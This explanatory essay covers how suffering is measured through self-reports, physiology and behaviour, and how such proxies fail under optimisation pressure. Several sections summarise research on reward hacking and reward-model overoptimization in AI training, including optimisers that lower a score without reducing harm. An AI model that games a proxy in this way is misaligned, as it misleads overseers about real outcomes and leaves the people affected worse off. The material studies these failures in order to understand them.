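# Measuring suffering: self-reports, bodily markers and behaviour, and how each can be gamed

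## What counts as a measure of suffering?

Suffering is an experience that feels bad to the one who has it. The cause may be bodily, like a burn or a tumour, but grief, fear and shame are suffering too. Medicine, public health and animal welfare law all aim to relieve suffering, but one creature cannot observe another's experience. A nurse can see a grimace, hear a patient answer "seven out of ten" and read a pulse from a monitor. Each of these is a signal, something observable from which people infer suffering. A signal becomes a proxy when people use it in place of suffering, by charting it, setting targets for it or paying for reductions in it. Every measure of suffering is a proxy, so the practical question is how far it can differ from the experience, especially once somebody is trying hard to bring it down.

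### Suffering, pain, nociception and distress

In ordinary speech, people use these four words interchangeably, which causes some of the trouble with measurement. Pain has a more or less official definition, set by the International Association for the Study of Pain (IASP), the main scientific society in the field. *The Revised IASP definition of pain* (2020), by Raja, Carr and colleagues, defines it as an unpleasant sensory and emotional experience of the kind that goes with actual or possible tissue damage, or one that resembles it. The older wording, from 1979, mentioned experiences that people describe in terms of such damage, which seemed to imply that someone had to be able to speak to be in pain. Peter Singer, Adam Shriver and Nicholas Shea, three philosophers whom the IASP consulted, objected that the old definition confused what it is to be in pain with how to tell that someone is.

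Nociception is the nervous system's detection of harmful stimuli. Nerve fibres carry the signal to the spinal cord, which can trigger a reflex or raise blood pressure without involving the brain. Nociception can therefore occur without pain. *Nociception versus Pain*, a page from the University of California, San Francisco, gives the standard example of a patient under general anaesthesia whose heart speeds up when the surgeon cuts, but who feels nothing. Pain can also occur without nociception. Some people develop it after a stroke has injured the brain, though nothing is harming the part of the body that hurts.

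A person can suffer while in good health. *What is suffering in animals?* (Weary, 2013) retells the sociologist Arthur Frank's account of waiting a month for a biopsy after an irregular chest X-ray. The biopsy came back clear. He had been in good health all month, but he was miserable. Later he had tendonitis in his shoulder, which was extraordinarily painful, but he knew what it was and that it would pass, and he described the episode as pain with more annoyance than suffering. Distress is a looser term than pain or suffering and covers almost any state of upset or strain. A student flustered on the night before an exam is in distress, but she isn't in pain and few people would say that she is suffering.

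Frank's shoulder made him suffer in the broad sense, because it felt bad. Frank had a narrower sense in mind, in which suffering takes more than an unpleasant feeling. Marian Dawkins, who studies animal behaviour, tried to define that narrower sense by the feeling's intensity and duration. Weary doubts that this helps much, because if a lame cow has a foot ulcer that will hurt badly for weeks, we can simply say how badly and for how long. That is a reason to start from the broad sense when measuring suffering. It includes mild cases, but a scale can record them as mild, whereas a narrower definition would leave them unmeasured.

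### Cassell's account and its critics

The most influential narrow account of suffering comes from Eric Cassell, a New York physician. *The Nature of Suffering and the Goals of Medicine* (Cassell, 1982) begins with a 35-year-old sculptor whose breast cancer had spread. She was in severe pain, but she also suffered from weakness in the hand she sculpted with, from what the treatment did to her looks, from the fear that friends would stop visiting, and from hope, because each new course of chemotherapy exposed her to another disappointment. She "had to be asked" what made her suffer, because her doctors could not have guessed all of this and because she would call some parts of her illness painful or distressing but not a source of suffering.

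Cassell concluded that suffering is "severe distress associated with events that threaten the intactness of the person". For him, a person includes a body, a past, a family, social roles and an expected future, and a threat to any of these can cause suffering. His best evidence is that pain and suffering can vary independently. One patient managed the pain in her leg with small doses of codeine while she thought it was sciatica, but needed far more once she learned it was cancer. People writhing with kidney stones may say they are not suffering, because they know what the pain is. Once doctors have shown dying cancer patients that drugs can control their pain, the patients will often decline the drugs and put up with the same pain. If Cassell is right, a pain score can stay the same while suffering, in his sense, decreases.

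Cassell's account also ties suffering to the future, since a threat is something that has not happened yet. *Pain and Suffering*, an encyclopedia entry that sets out the same view, concludes that only persons suffer, because bodies have no idea of the future. A newborn with a broken arm would then be in pain but would not suffer, and the same would be true of an injured pig. Critics find this hard to accept. Brady (2025), in *Why We Should Be Experientialists about Suffering*, quotes the paediatric ethicist Tyler Tate, who points out that Cassell's criteria require language, agency and a sense of time, none of which a newborn has.

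In 2022 Peter Stilwell and colleagues revised Cassell's account of suffering. They proposed four attributes of pain-related suffering, which PainSci's *What is Pain-Related Suffering?* summarises: it is related to pain but distinct from it, it is subjective, it feels bad, and it disrupts the sufferer's sense of self. The third attribute removes a circularity, since Cassell had explained suffering as "distress", a word that needs explaining just as much. The fourth resembles Cassell's view, but Stilwell and colleagues allow for a "minimal self", the bare sense that an experience is one's own, which requires no life story or plans.

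Interviews that the same group held with twelve people in chronic pain lend this idea some support. Svenaeus (2026) quotes several passages from them in *The importance of enworlded selfhood for understanding chronic pain-related suffering*. One participant felt like a ball of pain and no longer a person, and another lost track of whether it was day or night. At its worst, their pain seems to have stopped the self-reflection that Cassell's account requires, yet it would be odd to say that they stopped suffering at that point. The participants were describing these states from memory, which can be faulty, but their accounts are evidence against making self-reflection a condition of suffering.

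The dispute continues. In *Defining suffering in pain*, Noe-Steinmüller, Scherbakov and colleagues (2024) reviewed the literature and again centred their definition on a perceived threat to the self and to one's identity as a person. Stilwell's group again objected that this leaves out animals, small children and people with severe cognitive disabilities. Brady instead defines suffering as an unpleasant experience together with a desire that it stop. He argues that if an infant can want warmth, there is no obvious reason why it cannot want an unpleasant feeling to end. Weary keeps more of the narrow sense and looks for evidence of it in animals, counting pain as suffering when signs of low mood or fear come with it.

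A few philosophers go further and separate suffering from experience altogether, so that a person whose life is going badly suffers even while feeling fine. Brady objects that grief is clearly suffering, yet mourning a death is part of living well, and people would think less of someone who felt nothing. Suffering therefore cannot simply be the opposite of flourishing, and a measure of how well a life is going would not be a measure of suffering.

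### Three families of signal and no gold standard

The first kind of measure is the self-report, which is anything people say, write or mark on a scale about how they feel. Hospitals rely on ratings from 0 to 10, and government statisticians ask whole populations similar questions. Palliative care, the branch of medicine that cares for people with serious illness, uses broader instruments. Some, as Fajardo-Chica describes in *The dual structure of 'total pain'* (2026), break suffering down into symptoms such as pain, breathlessness and spiritual distress. Others assess suffering as a whole. In PRISM, for example, patients show without words how close their illness is to the self.

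Bodily markers include heart rate, sweating, stress hormones and brain activity. Experimental psychologists record them, anaesthetists watch pulse and blood pressure in patients who cannot speak, and animal scientists take hormone samples. The remaining kind of measure is behaviour, such as crying, facial expressions, limping, guarding a sore limb or choosing one place over another. Carers of newborns and of people with advanced dementia depend on it, as do vets and farmers.

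Many clinicians call self-report the "gold standard", which ordinarily means a measure good enough to judge the others by. Prkachin and Hammal (2021), in *Automated Assessment of Pain*, accept that it is adequate for many purposes but list its weaknesses: it is subjective, it is sometimes unreliable, and its numbers are hard to interpret, since the step from 2 to 3 may not be the same size as the step from 8 to 9. The physiotherapist Tory Madden, in IASP's *But they walked, hopped and jumped on it!*, recalls that students always ask about the patient who jogs and hops on a bad ankle and then rates the pain at ten. Her teachers replied that the pain is as bad as the patient says. Madden came to see that the rating is itself behaviour, and that nobody can check how closely it matches what the patient feels.

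Validating measures of suffering is circular because they are checked against one another. Researchers who want to show that a bodily marker or a facial expression indicates pain usually compare it with what people report. Agreement gives some reason to trust the new measure, but any faults in the reports carry over to it. When a report itself looks doubtful, it can be checked only against the body and behaviour. *Measuring pain and nociception*, an overview of methods, explains that bodily measures are not specific to pain and that self-reports have no objective standard to be checked against. Agreement among self-reports, bodily markers and behaviour is reassuring, but Madden's IASP article notes that they often agree less well than one might expect. When they disagree, there is no independent measure to show which is wrong.

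Animals cannot report their pain, so researchers have to test possible signs of it in other ways. *A Review of Pain Assessment in Pigs* (Ison, Clutton and colleagues, 2016) describes how they observe an animal before and after a procedure that should hurt, compare it with one that was only picked up and held, check whether a painkiller reduces the supposed sign of pain, and check whether the sign increases with the severity of the injury. These are good tests, but each depends on the assumption that the procedure hurts or that the drug relieves pain.

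Ison and colleagues say that a measure of pain should be valid, reliable and sensitive. A valid measure picks up pain and not something related, such as fear. In one study, piglets stood more and lay down less after tail docking, but so did piglets that were only handled, so standing was a sign of handling. A reliable measure gives the same result when two observers use it, or when one observer uses it twice. Bathroom scales that always read two kilos heavy are reliable but not valid. A sensitive measure detects slight pain and keeps rising as pain gets worse. A scale that stops at ten can't keep rising, because a patient who answers ten on Monday and feels worse on Tuesday can only answer ten again.

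### What an optimiser does with a number

A measure can pass all three tests in a study where nobody has a stake in the result, but it may become less reliable when someone wants the number to fall. An optimiser is a person, institution or AI system that searches for actions that lower a chosen number, such as a manager who tries two staff rotas and keeps whichever scores lower. The optimiser needs a common scale to compare its options, and it can't measure suffering directly, so it ranks them by a proxy. Anything that lowers the proxy then looks like progress, even if suffering hasn't fallen. This is an example of Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure tends to stop being a good measure once people make it a target.

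Imagine a surgical ward where a nurse enters a pain rating from 0 to 10 for each patient every four hours, and where the hospital has told the manager to get the total down. The total is

M = Σ m(sᵢ, xᵢ), added up over every patient i in the count C.

Here sᵢ is how much patient i suffers, m is the resulting rating, and xᵢ is everything else that affects the rating, such as pride, drowsiness or fear of annoying the staff.

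A ward's total pain score can fall in four ways. The first is relief. A woman with a new hip rates her pain at eight, a nurse straightens a kink in the line from her painkiller pump, and an hour later she rates it at three. Her suffering, s, has fallen, and she is otherwise intact. The second is masking, in which the reported score, x, changes but the suffering continues. A man who would have said ten says five because he has heard that anyone who answers above six stays another night. The third is removal, in which suffering ends only because consciousness does. A doctor sedates a patient who has been answering five so deeply that he no longer wakes for the rounds, and the nurse enters a zero. The fourth is exclusion, in which C, the set of patients counted, shrinks. A nurse had been entering five for a woman with dementia who cannot use the scale, judging by her face and her moans. The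 manager then decides that the total should include only patients who can answer for themselves, so her score is dropped although she moans as before.

Gaming means lowering a signal of suffering by any means other than relief, and it doesn't require an intent to deceive. The man in the second bed wants to go home, and the manager may sincerely believe that guessed ratings are bad data. Different ways of lowering a signal don't always look different to an observer. A drug that paralysed the muscles but left the mind awake would make a patient as still and quiet as the sedated man, and would be a terrible form of masking. The manager's chart shows the same five-point fall for all four beds.

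## Why does a measure fail when it becomes the target?

The pain score on the surgical ward was a fair guide to suffering until the hospital told the manager to lower it. Goodhart's law is named after the economist Charles Goodhart, who described the same problem in monetary policy in 1975, but the law does not explain how a measure goes wrong. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four mechanisms: regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial. They often occur together, but some do much more damage than others.

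### Regressional: selecting for luck

Suppose a health service tries out fifty pain programmes and plans to keep the best. Write each programme's average pain score as

M = S + e,

where S is how much its patients suffer and e is the error, meaning everything else that moves the score, such as a run of stoical patients or a nurse who rounds down. The programme with the lowest M probably has a low S. It probably has a low e as well, because good luck moves a programme up the ranking just as relief does. Its patients are therefore likely to be suffering more than their score suggests. This is regressional Goodhart, and no inexact measure escapes it.

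The size of the effect is easy to work out when S and e are independent and both follow a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve. The best estimate of S from M is then a straight line, whose slope is the covariance of S and M divided by the variance of M. Since e has nothing to do with S, the covariance of S with S + e is simply Var(S), the variance of S. The variance of M is Var(S) + Var(e). So if a programme scores D points below the average, its patients' real suffering is lower, on average, by

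D × Var(S) / (Var(S) + Var(e)).

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) proves this formula in the context of AI training. If suffering varies between programmes with a standard deviation of 2 points and the error with a standard deviation of 1, the variances are 4 and 1, so the real share of a measured gain is 4/(4 + 1), or 80%. A programme that measures 3 points better than average is then really about 2.4 points better. If the error varies as much as the suffering, only half the measured gain is real.

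The share stays the same however large D is. The health service should discount the winner's apparent gain, but picking the lowest M is still its best choice. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, call this the benign case. The correlation between measure and goal approaches zero among the best scorers, but the goal keeps improving.

They also drop the assumption that the error is independent of the goal. If C is the covariance between suffering and error, the share becomes

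(Var(S) + C) / (Var(S) + Var(e) + 2C).

They show that harder selection still helps as long as suffering varies more than the error does. Otherwise, the share can be negative. For example, some programmes might teach patients not to complain, and those patients might get less treatment as a result. Suffering would then be highest where the error lowers the score most, so C would be negative. If Var(S) = 4, Var(e) = 9 and C = −5, the share is −1/3, so every 3 points of apparent improvement go with one extra point of suffering.

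### When the error has heavy tails

Enormous errors are frequent enough to matter when error is heavy-tailed, but almost never occur when it is normally distributed. A charity might rank programmes by points of pain relieved per thousand pounds. The programmes' true results might differ by a factor of ten, but a misplaced decimal point also multiplies a result by ten, and a spreadsheet that counts the same patient afresh each day for a year can multiply it by 365. If the charity compares a dozen programmes, the top one is probably good. If it compares ten thousand, most of those at the top will be about average programmes with spreadsheet errors in their results.

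*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves a general version of this. If the error is independent of the true benefit and has a sufficiently heavier tail, then as the optimiser raises the threshold for measured benefit, the expected true benefit of the options that meet it falls back to the average for all options. The optimiser then does no better than choosing at random. If the error is independent and light-tailed, and the true benefit has no upper limit, the expected true benefit rises without limit as the threshold rises.

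*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) offers a rule of thumb for how narrowly the charity can select when errors are heavy-tailed. With a correlation of 0.9 between measure and goal, selecting more narrowly than roughly the top half can be counterproductive. A correlation of 0.99 supports selecting the top 14%, and safely selecting the top 1% takes a correlation of 0.99995. Under the paper's approximation for normal errors, a correlation of 0.99 would keep the measure informative down to about one candidate in 50 billion. The safe limit therefore depends on how the errors are distributed as well as on the correlation. For suffering, nobody can calculate the correlation, because suffering itself is unobservable.

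When a measure's error is heavy-tailed and also depends on the goal, pushing the measure up can lower the goal, not just fail to raise it. Majka and El-Mhamdi construct a case in which the largest errors occur where the goal is lowest, so the goal falls to its minimum as the measure rises.

The weakness of a rating from 0 to 10 is that patients can reach zero in several ways. The rating cannot go below zero, so it has no heavy tail in the strict sense.

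### Extremal: leaving the range that anyone checked

On an ordinary ward, patients who ask for painkillers less often are probably in less pain. But a health service that searched for the wards with the fewest requests would eventually find some with none, where the call bell may be broken or the patients too weak to press it. The link between fewer requests and less pain held on the wards where somebody had checked it, but the search picked out wards unlike those. Manheim and Garrabrant call this extremal Goodhart, and compare it to a wind gauge that reads too low in winds stronger than it was built for.

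Gao and colleagues' experiment gives the clearest picture of what can follow. They had a large program stand in for human judges, trained smaller programs to predict its verdicts, and then searched for the answers that the small programs scored highest. Because the "true" judge was itself a program, they could read off the true score at every stage, which nobody can do with suffering. The true score rose at first and then fell, while the proxy score went on rising. When the search simply picked the best of many answers, the true gain followed the curve

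R = d(α − βd),

where d measures how far the chosen answers have moved from the system's usual ones, and α and β are constants that depend on the proxy. The gain peaks at d = α/2β and has vanished by α/β, twice as far out. Gao and colleagues fitted this curve to searches over up to 1,000 answers, and it went on to predict searches over 60,000.

Independent normal error cannot explain the fall, because regressional Goodhart shrinks a gain but never reverses it. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to extremal Goodhart. For example, a small program might learn that longer answers are better, which is true for answers of ordinary length but not for very long ones.

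### Causal: buying the score directly

Masking is a case of what Manheim and Garrabrant call metric manipulation, one form of causal Goodhart. In their example, a teacher changes pupils' grades without increasing what they know.

A hypothetical ward has 100 patients whose suffering averages 6 and whose scores are accurate at first. The director has 600 units of money and judges every purchase by its effect on the average score. Relief, such as an extra visit from the pain team, costs 2 units for each point it takes off one patient's suffering, and the score falls with the suffering. Masking lowers only the score and costs 1 unit per point. For example, a nurse might mention, before asking for the rating, that high scores delay discharge.

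The ward starts with 100 × 6 = 600 points of recorded pain. If the director spends everything on relief, she removes 300 points, and both the average score and the average suffering fall to 3. If she spends everything on masking, she removes all 600 points from the record, and the average score falls to 0 while the average suffering stays at 6. If she goes by the score, she buys masking and reports twice the improvement that relief would have brought.

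Each option buys a fixed number of points per unit of money, so she spends everything on masking if it is the cheaper way to gain points, and nothing on it otherwise.

| Price of masking per point | What the director buys | Average score | Average suffering |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | Masking, with 300 units left over | 0 | 6 |
| 1 | Masking | 0 | 6 |
| 1.5 | Masking | 2 | 6 |
| 2 | Either, or a mixture | 3 | 3 to 6 |
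| 3 | Relief | 3 | 3 |

The outcome changes abruptly when the price of masking crosses 2. Just below that price, the score ends slightly under 3 while suffering stays at 6, whereas just above it both end at 3. An inspector who saw only the scores could hardly tell the two wards apart, though patients on one suffer twice as much. The hospital could protect its patients without improving the pain scale, by making masking more expensive or relief cheaper. When masking costs half a unit, the director leaves 300 units unspent that could have paid for relief, because the score is already at its minimum.

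Real prices vary more, since some patients only need a pillow or a dose that somebody forgot. If the first point of relief for each patient cost half a unit, the director would buy those 100 points first, for 50 units, and then mask the remaining 500. Pressure to lower the score would at first reduce suffering to 5, but after that suffering would stay at 5 while the score fell to 0.

So far the patients are no worse off than when they started, but only because the 600 units were new money. *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (2026) models an agent that divides its effort among several qualities, only some of which count in its evaluation. In the model, the agent under-invests most in the qualities that don't count. On the ward where masking costs 1.5, the score stops falling at 2, when the money runs out. If nobody records pain at night, the director can lower the score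 further by moving night nurses to the day shift and having them coax down the ratings. Suffering would then rise above 6.

### Adversarial: paying someone else to lower it

The director set her own target and spent her own budget, whereas adversarial Goodhart needs a second party with its own goals. Manheim and Garrabrant call one version the cobra effect, after a story about colonial India in which the British authorities paid a bounty for dead cobras and people began breeding cobras to collect it.

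A ministry that wanted to reduce severe pain might pay clinics a fee each time a patient's pain fell from severe to mild. A clinic could then delay the morning painkiller until noon and collect the fee every day. Its patients would suffer more than before the scheme began, even though every recorded fall in pain would be real. A clinic unwilling to do this might instead stop accepting people with chronic pain, whose scores seldom improve. According to Campbell's law, named after the social scientist Donald Campbell, the more people rely on a social indicator to make decisions, the more pressure there is to corrupt it and the more it distorts the activity it was meant to monitor.

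Luck doesn't become more cunning when a health service tightens its rules, whereas a clinic can look for whatever the new rules have missed.

### Is there a proxy that nobody can game?

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, study this question in reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error to collect reward. They call a proxy unhackable if no change of policy, the program's rule for what to do in each situation, can raise the proxy while lowering the true reward. One of their examples is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, which its owner values equally. A proxy that counts only the attic and the bedroom is unhackable, because ignoring the kitchen can at worst make a better result score the same as a worse one. A proxy that counts only the attic is hackable, because it ranks a clean attic above a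 clean bedroom and kitchen together.

That encouraging result depends on the robot having only a few options. Skalse and colleagues proved that when the program can choose from all policies, including those that leave some actions to chance, only two kinds of proxy are unhackable. One ranks every policy exactly as the true reward does. The other ranks all policies as equal, so it is useless.

Suppose that policies may begin with the toss of a weighted coin, and that an informative proxy never contradicts the true reward. The proxy and the true reward must then share a best policy and a worst policy. Using the coin to choose between these two gives a scale from worst to best as its weighting changes. Any other policy ties with the coin toss at some weighting when judged by the true reward, and at some weighting when judged by the proxy. If those weightings differed, a coin weighted halfway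 between them would beat the policy on one measure and lose to it on the other, which contradicts the assumption. The weightings therefore always match, so the proxy ranks all policies as the true reward does.

"Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking" proves that for any finite list of policies that don't all have the same effect, some informative proxy is unhackable without being a perfect copy of the true reward. A hospital that chooses among five fixed protocols is therefore better placed than one that can adjust staffing, timing and wording by degrees. It still has to find the right proxy, and the proof helps with that only if the hospital already knows how the five protocols compare in suffering.

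This definition of hacking is very strict. A proxy counts as hackable if it ranks even one pair of policies in the wrong order, including a pair no optimiser would ever come across, and Skalse and colleagues themselves write that "hackability is far from a guarantee of hacking". *Correlated Proxies* (2024) proposes a looser test for proxies that correlate with the true reward under ordinary behaviour. As *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) restates it, such a proxy is hackable if the policy that maximises it scores lower on the true reward than the ordinary behaviour did. That is closer to what a patient would care about. Under this test, the director who spent 600 units on masking would not count as hacking the measure, because her patients ended up exactly where they began.

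*Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Hayman and colleagues, 2024) tests how often optimising a proxy harms the true goal. The researchers built thousands of small artificial worlds, such as grids to cross and trees to climb, and gave each a true reward and a series of proxies that differed from it to varying degrees. They then optimised the proxies progressively harder. In 19.3% of the experiments, the true reward ended below a level it had reached earlier.

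The paper explains the drop with geometry. Every possible policy is a point inside a solid with flat faces, and each reward is a direction. An optimiser starts inside the solid and moves in the proxy's direction. If the true reward points roughly the same way, both improve at first. When the optimiser reaches a face, which marks a limit on what is possible, it can only slide along the face in whichever direction still raises the proxy, and that direction may lead away from the true reward. The ward's budget is a limit of this kind. While there is money to spare, the ward can improve pain scores without taking anything else away from patients. Once the money runs out, it can improve them further only by spending less on something else.

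### When optimising a proxy helps

In about four out of five of Karwowski's experiments, pushing the proxy to its maximum caused no such drop. The experiments used simple simulated worlds and random rewards, so we can infer little about hospitals from that proportion, but they show that optimising a proxy does not always end badly. The drops were also rarer when the proxy pointed in nearly the same direction as the true reward.

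In *Against Proxy Optimization*, the philosopher Sven Neth looks for the conditions under which maximising a proxy does harm rather than good. He starts from a theorem by Simon Zhuang and Dylan Hadfield-Menell. If resources are limited and a proxy leaves out some of the things that matter, maximising it eventually drives those things down to their lowest possible level. Neth points out that this may still be better than doing nothing. In his example, the value of a world is its happiness plus its beauty, and a planner who maximises happiness alone ends with a world worth about 4.25. That is a serious loss if the world began with 3 of each, for a total of 6, but a small gain if it began with 2 of each, for a total of 4.

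Neth's condition for harm, Actual Balance, is that something the proxy omits is now above its minimum, and that any world where it fell to that minimum would be worse than the present one. A good hospice, where patients have company, quiet and time with their families, meets this condition, so its staff should be wary of maximising a pain score. A field hospital that has run out of morphine has much less to lose. The condition also explains why minimum standards help. A rule that sets the number of night nurses, for example, raises the minimum to which the unmeasured things can fall. Neth's results concern the long run, though, and don't show how soon the harm would arrive.

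Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, address how far one can push. Their setting resembles Gao's, with a proxy that a program learns from comparisons between pairs of answers. They find that the real gain grows roughly as

√min(log N, K),

where N is the number of comparisons and K is how far the optimiser may move from its starting behaviour. When K exceeds about log N, the data can no longer support further gains, and more optimisation risks doing harm. The logarithm makes data a weak remedy. Doubling the gain that the data can support means raising N to the fourth power, so a proxy built on a thousand comparisons would need about a trillion.

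Maier, Maier and David (2025), in *Take Goodhart Seriously*, argue that nobody can say in advance how far a proxy can safely be optimised, because nobody can describe mathematically how it differs from the real goal. They conclude that developers of general-purpose AI should accept a fixed limit on optimisation. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (2026) sets out the underlying worry that optimising the world for even a slightly altered description of what people value could produce a world with little value in it. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, prove that under certain conditions a sufficiently capable optimiser with a fixed, outcome-based goal will bring about catastrophe, because specifying a safe goal would take an impractical amount of information. But they also prove that an optimiser with suitably limited capability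 produces valuable results, which agrees with Neth's view that moderate optimisation of a decent proxy can do good.

Researchers still disagree about whether anyone can tell when to stop optimising the proxy. Karwowski and colleagues devised a stopping rule that prevented every drop in the true reward, but it gave up an average of between 10% and 44% of the achievable reward, depending on the type of world. The rule also requires a known limit on how far the proxy can diverge from the truth. Neth suggests stopping when things start to get worse, on the assumption that people have a general sense of whether they are. That assumption is often reasonable in public policy but harder to make about suffering, because a hospital gets its general sense of how patients are doing from their ratings, faces and complaints, and the optimiser may have learned to suppress those signs.

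## How well do people's reports in the moment track suffering?

The obvious way to find out whether people are suffering is to ask them. Asking at the time is best, because later ratings depend on memory, which can be inaccurate. But even in the moment, people use rating scales differently, and they sometimes have reasons to choose a number that is too low.

### Sampling a day

In experience sampling, researchers ask people at moments spread through the day how they feel right then. The psychologists Mihaly Csikszentmihalyi and Reed Larson developed the method in the 1970s using pagers and paper booklets, which phones have since replaced. The researcher divides the waking day into blocks, say eight blocks of two hours, and the phone sounds at a random moment in each. The volunteer has a few minutes to answer short questions about what they are doing, who they are with and how strongly they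 feel each of several emotions. Researchers usually discard late answers, because someone who replies an hour later is relying on memory. They average each person's answers before averaging across people, so that a volunteer who answers every prompt counts no more than one who misses half.

Participants in a chronic pain workshop held by NIH, the main US funder of medical research, favoured prompting patients repeatedly over asking for a single score. They noted that pain can vary so much within a day that many patients cannot say what their "average" pain is.

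Here is an invented day for a warehouse worker with a bad back, who rates three feelings from 0 (not at all) to 6 (very strongly).

| Prompt | Activity | Content | In pain | Worried | Strongest feeling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 07:40 | Breakfast with her daughter | 5 | 1 | 2 | Contentment |
| 09:25 | Bus to work | 2 | 3 | 1 | Pain |
| 11:50 | Lifting boxes | 1 | 5 | 2 | Pain |
| 14:10 | Lunch with colleagues | 4 | 2 | 1 | Contentment |
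| 16:30 | Lifting boxes | 2 | 6 | 3 | Pain |
| 17:45 | Bus home | 3 | 2 | 2 | Contentment |
| 20:15 | Dinner | 5 | 2 | 1 | Contentment |
| 22:05 | Television | 4 | 3 | 1 | Contentment |

Her pain ratings add up to 24, so her average over the eight prompts is 3. The economists Daniel Kahneman and Alan Krueger proposed a different summary in 2006, the U-index, where U stands for "unpleasant" or "undesirable". It is the share of time in which a person's strongest feeling is a negative one:

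U = Σ hⱼIⱼ / Σ hⱼ,

where hⱼ is the length of period j, and Iⱼ is 1 if the strongest feeling in that period is negative and 0 otherwise. Each of her prompts stands for two hours, and pain is the strongest feeling at three of them, so her U-index is 6/16, or 37.5%. Eight prompts are not many. The sampling error on that figure is about 17 percentage points, and a week of similar days would bring it down to between 6 and 7.

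Either the average or the U-index can change while the other stays the same. If a painkiller took her late-morning pain from 5 to 2, her average would fall to about 2.6, but her U-index wouldn't change because she would still be more uncomfortable than content. If she listened to music on the morning bus and her contentment rose from 2 to 4, her U-index would fall to 25% even though her back hurt as much as before. The U-index also counts an hour of mild boredom the same as an hour of agony, as long as no pleasant feeling outweighs either.

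Prompts interrupt people, and some jobs don't allow interruptions. In 2004 Kahneman, Krueger and three colleagues introduced the day reconstruction method, which needs only one sitting. Participants divide the previous day into episodes and make notes that nobody else will read. For each episode they then report when it began and ended, what they were doing, who was there and how they felt. Researchers can then weight each episode by its length. If the warehouse worker spent 40 minutes on the morning bus and six hours lifting, her U-index over a 16-hour day would be about 42%.

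The researchers tried the method on 909 working women in Texas. Tiredness rose and fell over the reconstructed day much as it had in experience sampling studies of other people. This is good evidence that the method gets group averages right, but weaker evidence that it gets any one person's day right. Kahneman later wrote that American women in this research spent about 19% of their time in an unpleasant state. That average describes very few of them, because about half got through a whole day without an unpleasant episode, while a small minority felt bad for much of it.

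### Is one person's 7 another person's 7?

Hospitals generally ask a single question, how bad the pain is from 0 (no pain) to 10 (the worst pain imaginable). The top of the scale therefore depends on what the patient can imagine, and one person may give a 3 to pain that another would give a 7. The pain scientist Robert Dworkin told Kahn, who wrote about pain scales for a patients' charity, that "10 means different things to different people".

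A simple model shows when this matters. Write a patient's rating as

r = a + bs,

where s is how much it hurts, and a and b describe how that patient uses the scale. If a drug lowers s by 4 points for two patients, the rating of a patient with b = 1 falls by 4 and the rating of a stoic with b = 0.5 falls by only 2. Comparing patients with their own earlier ratings removes a, but not b. In a randomised trial, chance spreads the stoics fairly evenly between the drug and the placebo, so the trial can still show which works better. A comparison between two countries, or between men and women, has no such protection.

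The steps on the scale may not be equal either. John Farrar and colleagues (2001) pooled ten drug trials with 2,724 patients in chronic pain, and compared the change in each patient's pain rating with how much the patient said they had improved. A fall of about two points, or 30%, typically went with feeling "much improved". Patients who started with higher ratings needed a bigger fall in points to say this, but about the same percentage fall. The steps near the top of the scale may be smaller than those lower down, or people may judge improvement relative to where they began.

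If the steps on a rating scale are unequal, they can change which of two groups seems to be suffering more. The economists Timothy Bond and Kevin Lang made this argument in *The Sad Truth about Happiness Scales* (2019). Suppose every patient on Ward A rates their pain at 5, while on Ward B half the patients answer 2 and half answer 7. Ward B has the lower average, 4.5. But the ratings only give an order, not how much worse a 7 is than a 5. If each step up the scale doubled the suffering, we could replace each rating r with 2ʳ. Ward A would then score 32 and Ward B would score (4 + 128)/2 = 66, about twice as much. The ranking holds however the steps are spaced only if one ward has at least as large a share of patients above every point on the scale. Neither ward does here, because Ward A has a larger share above 3 and Ward B has a larger share above 6.

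Bond and Lang show that the problem persists even if feelings follow a bell curve. Suppose the two wards have means μA and μB and standard deviations σA and σB, and that Ward B has the lower mean but the wider spread. If suffering grows as eᶜʳ, Ward B has the higher average suffering whenever

c > 2(μA − μB) / (σB² − σA²).

With means of 5 and 4.5 and standard deviations of 1 and 2, the threshold is c = 1/3, so each step up would have to be about 40% worse than the one before for the ranking to reverse. Bond and Lang re-examined nine well-known findings about happiness, and none held under every permissible way of stretching the scale.

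People with cluster headaches, which are among the most painful conditions known, sometimes rate an attack at 11 out of 10, so it's plausible that their scale stretches sharply at the top. The argument that some ways of stretching the scale are far-fetched therefore works better for life satisfaction than for pain.

In *The Scientific Value of Numerical Measures of Human Feelings* (2022), Caspar Kaiser and Andrew Oswald tested whether people's ratings of their feelings predict what they do later. They used about 700,000 observations from surveys that followed people in Britain, Germany and Australia for up to four decades. People who rated their feelings about a home, partner or job lower were more likely to leave it later, and low ratings of health predicted hospital visits. A single rating predicted these events better than a set of economic and social facts about the person. The relationship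 was close to a straight line, so the step from 3 to 4 changed the chance of leaving about as much as the step from 7 to 8.

Meaningless numbers would be unlikely to produce that result. But a straight-line relationship between ratings and actions doesn't prove that the steps in feeling are equal, because the chance of leaving may not rise evenly with misery. Most of the ratings were also of satisfaction, a considered judgement that can differ a good deal from how someone feels at a given moment. For pain itself, people who report more of it walk less, according to phone data presented at NIH's workshop.

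The U-index avoids part of the problem. It uses only which of a person's feelings are stronger than others at one moment, so it stays the same if she squeezes or stretches her ratings, as long as she does so in the same way for pleasant and unpleasant feelings. But it can't distinguish a rating of 4 from a rating of 10.

A person's own scale can also change. Kahn gives childbirth as an example. Afterwards, a woman who once called appendicitis a 9 might call the same pain a 6, because she now has something worse to compare it with. Somebody who has had back pain for ten years may report 4 where she used to report 7, and the rating alone can't show whether her back hurts less or the top of her scale has risen. People can similarly adapt to deprivation by coming to expect less.

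### A survey of extreme suffering

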